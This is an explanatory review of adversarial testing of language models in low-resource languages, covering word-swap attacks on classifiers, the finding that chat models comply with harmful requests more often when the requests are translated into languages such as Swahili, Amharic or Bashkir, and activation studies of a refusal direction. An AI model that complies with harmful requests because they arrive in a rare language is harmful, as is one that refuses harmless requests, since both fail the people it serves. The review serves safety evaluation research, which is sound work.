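# Adversarial text for testing language models in low-resource languages, and what scarce benchmarks can show

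## What adversarial text and robustness mean, and what makes a language low-resource

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. People use these models to classify texts, translate and answer questions. An adversarial text is an input altered or written to make a model fail, although a competent reader would still know the right answer. Researchers use these texts to measure a model's robustness, meaning how well its behaviour holds up when the input changes in a way that should make no difference. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) call the field overwhelmingly English-centric in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, and they built what they present as the first adversarial benchmark (a shared, fixed set of test items for scoring models) for Tibetan script. Tibetan is a low-resource language, meaning that testers have little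 digital text, few labelled examples and few language tools to work with.

### How developers build the models under test

Developers build language models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns by predicting missing or next words in a very large body of unlabelled text, much of it web pages. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples labelled with the right answers, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, to produce a classifier for that one task. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions, and safety training teaches them to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A language that is rare on the web is usually rare in pretraining data too, and it may have no labelled examples for fine-tuning.

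Before a language model's network receives text, a separate program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The form of the text at this step can affect the model's accuracy. Tibetan writers put a small mark, the tsheg, between syllables, but the public corpus of Tibetan news has spaces instead. Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2023), in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, fine-tuned a multilingual model called CINO on three versions of the news documents. The smaller of their two CINO models reached 73.8% accuracy on the validation texts with spaces, 74.4% with nothing between the syllables and 76.0% with the tsheg restored. The lowest and highest results differed by about two points without any adversarial attack.

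Testers also differ in how much of a model they can see. With white-box access, they can see its weights and its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text). With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs, though a classifier's output may include the probability of each label. TSAttacker, the Tibetan attack in the CINO study, is a black-box method that needs those probabilities.

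### Perturbed texts for classifiers

For a classifier there is an exact definition. Let $F$ be a classifier that gives a text $x$ the most probable label out of a set $Y$:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_{k \in Y} P(k \mid x) = y$$

An attacker makes a small change, the perturbation $\delta$, and gets an altered text $x' = x + \delta$. The attack succeeds if

$$F(x') \neq y$$

while $x'$ stays close to $x$. The plus sign is loose notation, since $\delta$ stands for an edit such as a swapped word or a misspelling. "Close" also needs a definition, and attacks use different ones: a maximum number of edits, a minimum similarity between the old and new words, or a minimum similarity between the two sentences as some other model measures it.

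Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an English example in *TextAttack*. A sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After an attack program replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence as negative with 100% confidence, although any reader would still see it as positive.

The formula leaves out that last judgement. If the program had replaced "perfect" with "dreadful", $F(x') \neq y$ would also hold, but the classifier would be right. An adversarial text is therefore valid only if readers of the language agree that it keeps the original's meaning and label. Querying the victim model (the model the attacker generates the text against) cannot show whether it does.

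Robustness also depends on the attack, so a claim that a classifier is "robust", or that one language is more robust than another, means very little unless it specifies the attack. Morris and colleagues trained an older type of network on 3,000 sentences from a standard English sentiment dataset. It labelled 77.3% of the unaltered test texts correctly. On the same task, its accuracy fell to 59.0% under an attack that imitates typing errors, 23.5% under a stronger attack on single characters, and 2.2% under the synonym-swapping attack that produced the "spotless" example.

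### Harmful requests for chat models

In the other kind of test, testers write or translate requests that a chat model should refuse, rather than making small edits to an existing text. They usually pair these with requests that the model should answer. A harmful request still fits the broad definition of adversarial text when the model complies, because a competent reader of Swahili recognises a harmful request in Swahili as easily as an English reader does in English.

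Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open chat models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. Another language model, called a judge model, labeled which answers were refusals. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

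The harmless half of the test is needed to check whether a model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models tested, refused 43.5% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate for any of the six low-resource languages. But it also refused 39.8% of the harmless requests in Yoruba, so it hardly distinguished between the two, and the high refusal rate alone doesn't show that it was safest in that language. In Swahili it refused only 22.9% of the harmful requests and 9.0% of the harmless ones, a difference of 13.9 points, compared with 3.7 in Yoruba.

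A model's results on perturbed texts say little about its results on harmful requests, or the reverse. A perturbation test measures whether a label stays the same after a small edit, and it mostly probes a classifier's fine-tuning for one task. A harmful-request test measures whether safety training works in a given language, without needing to edit the request. A Tibetan news classifier could withstand every syllable swap tried on it, but this would be no evidence about refusal, because the classifier only labels text. Likewise, a chat model might refuse every harmful request in Amharic and still mislabel an Amharic film review with one misspelt word. The scoring also differs, since accuracy compares an output with a known label, whereas a refusal rate depends on how a person or model interprets a free-form answer.

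### Three measures, and what they leave out

Studies of perturbed texts mostly report three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model labels correctly. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy after the attack, in percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack changes the model's output.

Suppose the same kind of attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70% in English and from 65% to 40% in a low-resource language.

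| | English | Low-resource language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Accuracy after the attack | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Accuracy drop | 20 points | 25 points | 5 points |
| Drop as a share of clean accuracy | 22% | 38% | 16 points |

The 25 points in the top row measure how much worse the classifier serves speakers of the low-resource language when there is no attack. The robustness gap is 5 percentage points, which is how much more accuracy the attack removed in one language than in the other. The 22% and 38% are the shares of its original accuracy that the classifier lost to the attack in each language. All of these figures describe the same data correctly, so an author can choose one that makes the gap look small or large. Someone deciding whether to use the classifier at all probably cares most about the 40% accuracy.

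The relative figures make a weak classifier look fragile even when the attack causes no more errors than it does in a strong one. A drop of 20 points is a loss of 31% from an accuracy of 65%, but only 22% from 90%. The size of a drop also has to be read against chance, which depends on the number of labels. With two equally common labels, random guessing scores 50%, so the English classifier, at 90%, started 40 points above chance and the other, at 65%, only 15. With twelve equally common labels, chance is about 8%, so both could fall much further before reaching it. It is therefore safest to report clean accuracy and accuracy after the attack for each language, so that readers can calculate the drop themselves.

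Attack success rates need even more care because studies calculate them with different denominators. If the attack in the invented example only turns right answers into wrong ones, the success rates are 20% and 25% of all texts, but 22% and 38% of the texts that the classifier originally got right.

TSAttacker counts an attack as successful whenever the model's output changes, even if the original output was wrong. On Tibetan sentiment classification, with two labels and 1,000 test texts, the smaller CINO model's accuracy fell 22.4 points, from 74.3% to 51.9%, yet Cao and colleagues report a success rate of 63.8%. Both figures can be correct because, with only two labels, changing a wrong answer makes it right. If the attack ran on all 1,000 texts, about 431 answers went from right to wrong and about 207 from wrong to right (the sum is 638 and the difference 224). Almost a third of the "successes"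 would then be corrections, and the accuracy drop would reflect only about half of the new errors.

### What makes a language low-resource

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers published between 2017 and 2023 and found limited consensus on what "low-resource" means. Some papers defined it by the amount of data, others by the availability of linguists, software tools or computers, and many gave no definition. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, at 39.8% of the sample. Three criteria come up most often in testing language models, and they measure different things.

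One measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their pretraining text. Aziz and colleagues use it because developers seldom disclose their pretraining data. They count a language as high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Their low-resource group includes Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They call the share a "coarse resource proxy". It is coarse partly because Common Crawl computes it with a program that detects the main language of each document and can identify only 160 languages, so a language outside that list has no measured share, however much text its speakers have put online.

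Another criterion comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into six classes by how much data they have. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of entries in two large catalogues of language datasets. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages with almost no data of either kind, and class 5 holds seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Later studies group the classes into tiers. For example, *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium and classes 4 and 5 as high.

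The two schemes often classify languages differently. Dutch and Korean are both in class 4, but by Common Crawl share Dutch is high-resource and Korean is medium-resource. Swahili and Amharic are in class 2 and Sinhala is in class 0, according to the list in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), but all three are in the lowest Common Crawl tier. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes revising the classes to account for the amount of Common Crawl text. Translation research instead sets the threshold at one million pairs of matching sentences, though *Omnilingual MT* (2026) acknowledges that any such definition is "somewhat arbitrary".

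A perturbation test requires labelled data for the task being tested, because without it nobody can fine-tune a classifier or compute clean accuracy. A language's web share and its place in the six classes don't show whether such data exists, since a dataset of Amharic news topics can't be used to test Amharic sentiment. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues count datasets rather than examples because tasks need different amounts of data. A translation system needs millions of examples, while a competent question-answering model needs about 100,000. Researchers made the Tibetan sentiment data by translating 10,000 Chinese sentences by hand.

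A language's number of speakers is separate from whether it is low-resource. Joshi and colleagues compare two official national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The larger has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in dataset catalogues, while the smaller has 5,500 articles and 2 items. Their class 0 languages together have about a billion speakers, while class 1 includes Cherokee, with some 2,000 speakers, and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, with about 50,000. *BYOL* (2026), a method for adding languages to existing models, sorts languages by the number of words in a large web corpus (5 million to 2 billion counts as low-resource) and records speaker population on a second axis.

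Any of these labels can also become outdated. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that a language can be low-resourced at one time and later stop being so, as Arabic has. The six classes are based on counts made in 2020 or earlier, and studies in 2026 still use those classes. A robustness study that calls its language low-resource should therefore give the criterion, the figure and the date of the count.

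## Why robustness gaps tend to be larger in lower-resourced languages

A model can seem less safe in a low-resource language because the translator garbled the requests, or because the judge model misclassified the answers. To show that the gap lies in the model itself, a tester has to give it the same requests in every language, score all the answers the same way, and include harmless requests as a control. Finding the cause takes further experiments, some of which need access to the model's activations.

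### Measuring the gap

Aziz and colleagues used a design of this kind. They machine-translated one set of English requests into 22 other languages and tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training). The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages, so most of the drop occurs in languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests refused, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

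| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% / 0.9% | 74.4% / 2.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% / 0.6% | 69.8% / 1.1% | 32.5% / 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% / 1.7% | 92.5% / 1.6% | 70.3% / 10.1% |
| Average | 87.9% / 1.1% | 78.9% / 1.7% | 43.9% / 9.8% |

The harmless requests help identify refusals unrelated to harm, such as many of Qwen's in Yoruba. The models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages and about 1% in the high-resource ones, so controlling for these refusals widens the gap between the two language groups. The refusal rate for harmful requests is 44 points lower in the low-resource languages, but the difference between the harmful and harmless refusal rates is 53 points lower, falling from 87 points to 34.

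The low refusal rate on the harmless control requests shows that the models weren't refusing everything, but it doesn't show that their answers made sense. The judge model had instructions to label garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language answers as non-refusals, so a model that replied to everything with nonsense would also have low refusal rates on both halves of the test. Aziz and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the failure is selective, meaning that the models still answer harmless requests and answer the harmful ones too.

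The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Between the highest- and lowest-resource tiers, refusals of harmful requests fell by 57 percentage points in Qwen, 51 in Llama and only 24 in Gemma, although all three received the same translations. Languages within a tier also differ widely. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of the harmful requests and 1.0% of the harmless ones, close to its rates in Korean (88.3% and 1.6%), a medium-resource language. Llama refused only 57.0% of the harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, although the rate was 38 points higher when a guard model (a separate safety classifier) classified the same answers.

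The pattern is less regular in closed models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in ten languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests with translations by native speakers. They ran about 16 models at different settings for output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each request. The GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations.

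The reversal was large in Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. It matters less in DeepSeek, whose overall failure rate was only about 3%. The count of 22 also overstates how many separate models behave this way, since most of the configurations are the same few models at different settings. But Zhang and colleagues found the pattern again on a second benchmark, in 22 of 53 configurations, including eight GPT configurations. They also checked whether Grok's safe answers in low-resource languages were failures to understand the request, and found incomprehension in 2.2% of the answers, too few to remove the difference. However, their test included no harmless requests, so Grok may simply refuse more of everything in Bengali. Gaps tend to be larger in lower-resourced languages, but a tester can't assume this of an untested model.

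### Separating bad translations from bad safety

A poor translation can make a harmful request unrecognisable, so a tester needs to rule this out before looking for causes in the model. Aziz and colleagues translated their requests back into English and scored their similarity to the originals from 0 to 100. The harmful requests scored 94.5 in Sinhala and 93.7 in Polish. Yet Qwen refused 41.4% of them in Sinhala and 87.6% in Polish, so loss of meaning is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. However, this check can miss stilted Sinhala, which can still translate back into good English.

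Zhang and colleagues went further and tried to separate the causes statistically. They adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners need to distinguish a weak student from a hard question. The probability that model $j$ gives a safe answer to request $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

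Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the first bracket, $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in language $L$ than in English. In the second bracket, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of refusing the request in English, $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of refusing in language $L$ overall, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any further difficulty specific to this request in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

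A mistranslation should appear in $\tau$, because it affects one request in one language. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but it mattered much more in the extreme cases. Among these, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, including one that turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. They also asked native speakers about 30 perfect translations that still had an extreme $\tau$. In 12 of them, the speakers found a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, or wording that no longer sounded threatening.

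After adjusting for the overall effect of each language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The models' answers also varied more between attempts in the low-resource languages. Studies that collect only one answer per request, as Aziz and colleagues did, can miss this variation, because a model that refused a request once might answer it on the next attempt.

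### Safety training and pretraining text

Developers do most of their safety training in English. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding translated examples would close the robustness gap in an older model, Llama 2. They first measured how often the base version, which had only been pretrained, gave harmful answers in five high-resource and five low-resource languages, as categorized by a large translation project. They then fine-tuned it on safety examples machine-translated into all the languages. Next they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. They also tested Meta's released chat version.

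| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| With reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the base model was about equally unsafe in every language. The gap appeared when safety training worked better in high-resource languages, even though the training examples were the same in every language. The reward model was also less accurate in low-resource languages. Its choice between two answers matched people's preference 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is about chance.

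Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to pretraining. They argue that a model that has seen too little Hausa or Igbo can't learn much from safety examples in those languages. But the translation program may also have made the examples less useful. If the two answers in a pair no longer differ clearly in harmfulness after translation, no reward model can learn to tell them apart, however much Hausa it has seen. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

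Their harmful rate also needs careful reading, because it counts only relevant answers. Meta's chat version gave a relevant answer to 90.8% of the requests in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying these figures by the harmful rates shows that the share of all requests that got a harmful answer was higher in high-resource languages, at roughly 32%, than in low-resource ones, at roughly 21%. The same study's results for GPT-4 don't have this problem. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to between 18% and 27% of all requests in each of nine low-resource languages, and to at most 2% in each of nine high-resource ones.

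In the study's one direct test of the effect of pretraining text, Shen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text that included low-resource languages. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both the low-resource languages (from 70.6% to 68.2%) and the high-resource ones, so the extra text helped a little but did not narrow the gap.

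Other evidence for this cause is correlational. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and ordered the languages by the six classes of Joshi and colleagues. The model complied with 4.9% of the harmful requests in English (class 5), 24.7% in Belarusian (class 3), 61.5% in Yoruba (class 2), 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik (both class 1). This order is as expected if scarce data caused the problem. However, Belarusian is closely related to Russian, so the model may understand it partly through Russian text. Ivanova also had to rely on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, and was least confident in the Bashkir.

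Scarce text, at least as testers measure it, can't fully explain the gaps. In the same six languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of the harmful requests and Qwen refused 28.8%, though how rare those languages are on the web doesn't depend on the model. Google may have used more text in them for pretraining, or trained Gemma for safety in a way that transfers better.

### Tokens and comprehension

Tokenisers learn their tokens from the same unbalanced text, so they tend to split words in lower-resourced languages into many small pieces. The model then has to work out a word's meaning from pieces it has seldom seen together. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, name this as a possible cause of the safety gap in Amharic, which has its own script. Native speakers who read the models' Amharic answers found repeated syllables and corrupted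 characters. But the study did not vary the tokeniser, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from tokenisation.

Script alone is a poor predictor of the refusal rates. Llama refused 44.8% of harmful requests in Khmer, 40.9% in Sinhala and 40.2% in Burmese, each of which has its own script. In Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet, it refused 38.6% and 20.8%. A proper test of the effect of tokenisation would count tokens per word in each language or, better, train two versions of one model on the same text with different tokenisers.

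Tokenisation could matter more directly for a classifier under attack, because changing one character can change how the tokeniser splits the whole word. Cao and colleagues' Tibetan experiment found a small effect of this sort on unaltered texts, where the marks between syllables changed accuracy by about two points. The refusal results can't substitute for measurements of classifiers under attack. To compare classifiers' robustness gaps, a tester would need the same task, matching examples and an equally strong attack in each language, and the strength of a synonym attack is limited by the list of synonyms available.

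Weak comprehension is the hardest cause to separate from the others. A model that doesn't understand a request can't recognise it as harmful, but it can't give much useful help with it either. When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4, between 18% and 35% of its answers in low-resource languages were irrelevant, compared with at most 2% in high-resource ones. But at least a quarter of the relevant answers were harmful, so the model had often understood enough to comply.

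Single examples are less convincing. Oppong and colleagues present one of Mistral's Swahili answers as proof that the model understood a harmful request and complied in coherent Swahili. But according to their annotation of the same example, the model failed to understand one wording of the request and only partly understood the other.

Aziz and colleagues also gave their models Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam of four-option multiple-choice questions. In the four low-resource languages it covers, Qwen got 26% to 28% right and Gemma 23% to 29%, where guessing would give 25%. If these scores are a fair measure, Gemma understood almost nothing of the exam in Swahili but could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones nearly as well as it could in Korean. It seems more likely that something in the set-up kept the scores low. An English score from the same set-up would have shown whether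 it did.

### The harmfulness direction

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they examine the model's activations, using a method that requires only averaging and subtraction.

First they choose one layer of the network, $k$, and run a set of harmful and harmless requests through the model. For each request $x$ they record the activation at the last token, $h_k(x)$, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Then they average these lists separately for the harmful requests, giving $\mu_H$, and for the harmless ones, giving $\mu_N$. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

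$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

Any new request then gets a harmfulness score, which measures how far its activation lies along that direction:

$$s(x) = h_k(x)^\top v$$

Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the pooled activations of the ten high-resource languages. To check that it is related to refusal, they removed it from the activations while the models were answering, and found that they refused far fewer harmful requests in those languages. The effect was greatest at layer 15 in Qwen, layer 20 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama, so they used those layers for everything else.

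They next scored the requests in the other 13 languages with the same direction. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest values in the low-resource languages were far above 0.5. This was true in several cases where the model refused few harmful requests.

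What changed in the low-resource languages was the level of the scores. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests did in English or German, and so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding the direction back in increasing amounts:

$$h_k(x) \leftarrow h_k(x) + \lambda v$$

As $\lambda$ grew, Qwen refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but it needed a larger $\lambda$ there than in high-resource ones. The study concludes that the models mostly fail to act on a signal they already have. A follow-up study of a repair found that a few labelled examples in the target language were often enough to reset the threshold.

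A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may partly reflect differences in style or topic, because the harmful requests came from collections written to test safety and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful requests from MultiJail and from a benchmark for Indonesian languages, but they again paired them with harmless requests from Alpaca. Although these differences could make the requests easier to separate, the best classifiers for Llama reached only 0.77 and 0.71 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests), against 0.93 and 0.90 for Gemma. The claim that the signal is present therefore has weaker support for Llama.

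### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of measurement. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three chat models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using harmful requests that native speakers had corrected and then localised. They computed the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English, $r_{en}$, and the same difference in the other language, $r_\ell$, without scaling either to length one. The retained component is the percentage of the English difference that reappears in the other language:

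$$R = \frac{r_{en}^\top r_\ell}{r_{en}^\top r_{en}} \times 100 = \cos(r_{en}, r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}{\lVert r_{en} \rVert} \times 100$$

The separation between harmful and harmless requests along the English direction was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language pairings, for both literal translations and localised versions. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. For the literal translations, the separation was negative in six of the 12 pairings, meaning that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones.

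The second form of the formula splits $R$ into an angle and a length, and Oppong and colleagues report enough figures to calculate both. In the African languages, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages was 28% to 60% as long as in English, so $R$ would have been 28% to 60% if the difference had pointed in the same direction as in English. $R$ was close to zero because the two differences were nearly at right angles, with a cosine between −0.15 and 0.14 everywhere except Swahili in Llama (0.46). The models therefore respond differently to harmful and harmless requests in these languages, but not along the line that separates them in English.

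This is partly compatible with an AUC above 0.85, because AUC measures how often a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, regardless of the size of the difference. Suppose that in English the harmless requests score 0 on average and the harmful ones 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the model refuses any request scoring above 6. In another language the harmless requests also average 0 but the harmful ones average 2, with the same spread. The retained component is then 20%, and the model refuses almost nothing because hardly any harmful request reaches 6, but the AUC is still 0.92.

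The two results can't be reconciled this way when the retained component is very small. In the same example, retaining 10% would give an AUC of 0.76, and 5% would give 0.64. For 5% to give an AUC of 0.85, the average scores of harmful and harmless requests in English would have to be about 29 standard deviations apart, unless scores were much less spread out in the other language. A negative component is even harder to reconcile with a high AUC. It would mean that harmful requests score lower on average, so the AUC for the same direction and requests should be below 0.5 unless the distributions are very lopsided. The two studies must therefore have measured different things, and their methods differ in at least three ways.

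One factor is the refusal direction, which Oppong and colleagues took from English alone. Pooling ten languages should cancel out whatever is peculiar to any one of them. Aziz and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction and found that removing the pooled one reduced refusal more than removing the English one in Qwen and Gemma, and by about the same amount in Llama.

Another possible explanation is the choice of layer. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 in every model for these figures. Aziz and colleagues chose an adjacent layer for Qwen, so the choice can't explain much there, but the layer they chose for Llama was six layers earlier.

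The third difference, the choice of harmless requests, seems the most serious. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a prompt-safety dataset in English, collections of instructions in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, and a corpus of translated sentences in Twi. Their subtraction of the harmless average therefore captures both the effect of harm and the difference between the harmful and harmless datasets, which isn't the same in English as in Twi. This would turn $r_\ell$ away from the English direction even in a model that represented harm identically in both languages. It would also help explain why the literal and localised versions look so alike within each language (a cosine of 0.95 or more), since both calculations subtract the same harmless average.

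Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence that the signal exists at all, because they used matched requests and also changed the activations and observed the effect on refusal. The figure of under 10% is probably lower than a matched comparison would find. Neither study ran that comparison, which would compute both measures on the same activations, with English-only and pooled directions and the same harmless requests in each language.

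### Amharic and Swahili, model by model

The two studies share two languages and two models, so we can check whether refusal rates are higher where the retained component is larger. The refusal rates in this table are from Aziz and colleagues, and the retained components, for literal translations, are from Oppong and colleagues.

| Model | Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | English signal retained |
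|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amharic | 9.8% | 7.0% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | not measured |
| Gemma-2-9B | Amharic | 72.7% | 14.4% | not measured |
| Mistral-7B | Swahili | not measured | not measured | −7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Amharic | not measured | not measured | 2.1% |

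The measures agree in Llama, which distinguishes harmful from harmless requests fairly well in Swahili, where much of the English signal remains, and hardly at all in Amharic, where none of it remains. They disagree in Qwen, where the retained component is about the same in both languages, but the model refused more of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones only in Swahili. Swahili doesn't have a general advantage inside the models, since its component in Mistral is negative and lower than that of Amharic. Unfortunately, the measurement is missing for Gemma, the model that refuses well in both languages. A retained component near zero there would show that the measure has little to do with refusal.

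Results from other languages support a position between the two studies. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) proposed that one direction serves many languages. It tested directions taken from English and from three other languages in which the models refuse reliably. Ivanova points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language it covered. In her own tests, the direction for Bashkir was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer she used for extraction (a cosine of about −0.01), much like the results for Hausa or Amharic. But when she compared the directions at every layer, alignment with English was strongest at later layers for Bashkir and at earlier ones for Tajik, so a comparison at a single fixed layer can miss a signal present elsewhere in the network.

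Adding the English direction also partly helped in her experiment. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. If a weak signal were the only problem, strengthening it should have worked about as well in all three languages. Some of the remaining compliance must come from a later step, where the model has to turn the signal into a refusal in a language it writes badly.

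The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic. A classifier that Aziz and colleagues calibrated on a few Amharic examples flagged 84% of the harmful requests from Qwen's activations. They then added the direction to the flagged requests, but Qwen still failed to refuse many of them, amounting to 52% of all the harmful requests. Native speakers working with Oppong and colleagues found severe script corruption in Qwen's Amharic and answers that switched into Chinese or Japanese. The judge model counted garbled answers as non-refusals, so an unknown part of Qwen's 95.6% non-refusal rate in Amharic may come from useless text. An Amharic speaker could estimate how much by reading a sample of the answers.

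## Finding which tests already exist for a language

Before writing or translating anything, a tester should list what already exists for the language, because the gaps in the list determine which tests are possible.

| Resource | What a tester can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Labelled dataset for a task | Fine-tune a classifier or measure its clean accuracy |
| Model that covers the language | Generate adversarial texts against a victim model, or tell a safety failure from plain incomprehension |
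| Attack software | Produce perturbed texts in quantity without writing a new program |
| Perturbed-text benchmark | Compare a new model with earlier ones on the same altered texts |
| Harmful-request test | Measure refusal rates without first translating or writing requests |
| Guard model | Check a judge model's labels against a separate safety classifier |

A perturbation test needs labelled data, a victim model and an attack program, while a harmful-request test needs only a chat model that can answer in the language, and people who can check the requests and read the answers.

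Translation can fill some of the gaps. For example, a tester who has no guard model for a language can translate texts into English and classify them there. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. That study was about detecting toxic language, though, and the method depends on a program that translates the language well.

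### How many safety tests there are

Literature reviews give a rough idea of what a search will find. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main language-processing conferences and workshops of 2020 to 2024. They searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety", and 28% of the results were false positives, leaving a little over 200 relevant papers. English dominates these papers, and its lead grew over the period. Even Chinese, a high-resource language by any of the usual criteria, received about a tenth of the attention English did.

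Yong and colleagues also found that researchers rarely study a language other than English on its own, and that those who work on English often don't name the language. A safety paper that names no language is therefore probably about English, and a tester should look for smaller languages inside multilingual datasets.

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. Their datasets cover 111 languages, but Chinese appears 22 times and French 19 times, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear once each. For each of the six language classes defined by Joshi and colleagues, the review also counts how many datasets include at least one language from that class.

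| Class | Share of datasets with at least one such language |
|---|---|
| 5 (most data) | 89.7% |
| 4 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 48.7% |
| 2 | 28.2% |
| 1 | 20.5% |
| 0 (almost no data) | 7.7% |

These percentages all fit a total of 39 datasets, so the bottom row is probably three datasets for a class of 2,191 languages. The figures for the lower classes may be slightly low because the reviewers left out some single-language papers. But a dataset counts here if it includes just one language from the class, so the 28.2% isn't the chance that a given class 2 language appears in any of them. Only 30% of the datasets are explicitly described as containing adversarial examples, so a tester will often have to open the files to check.

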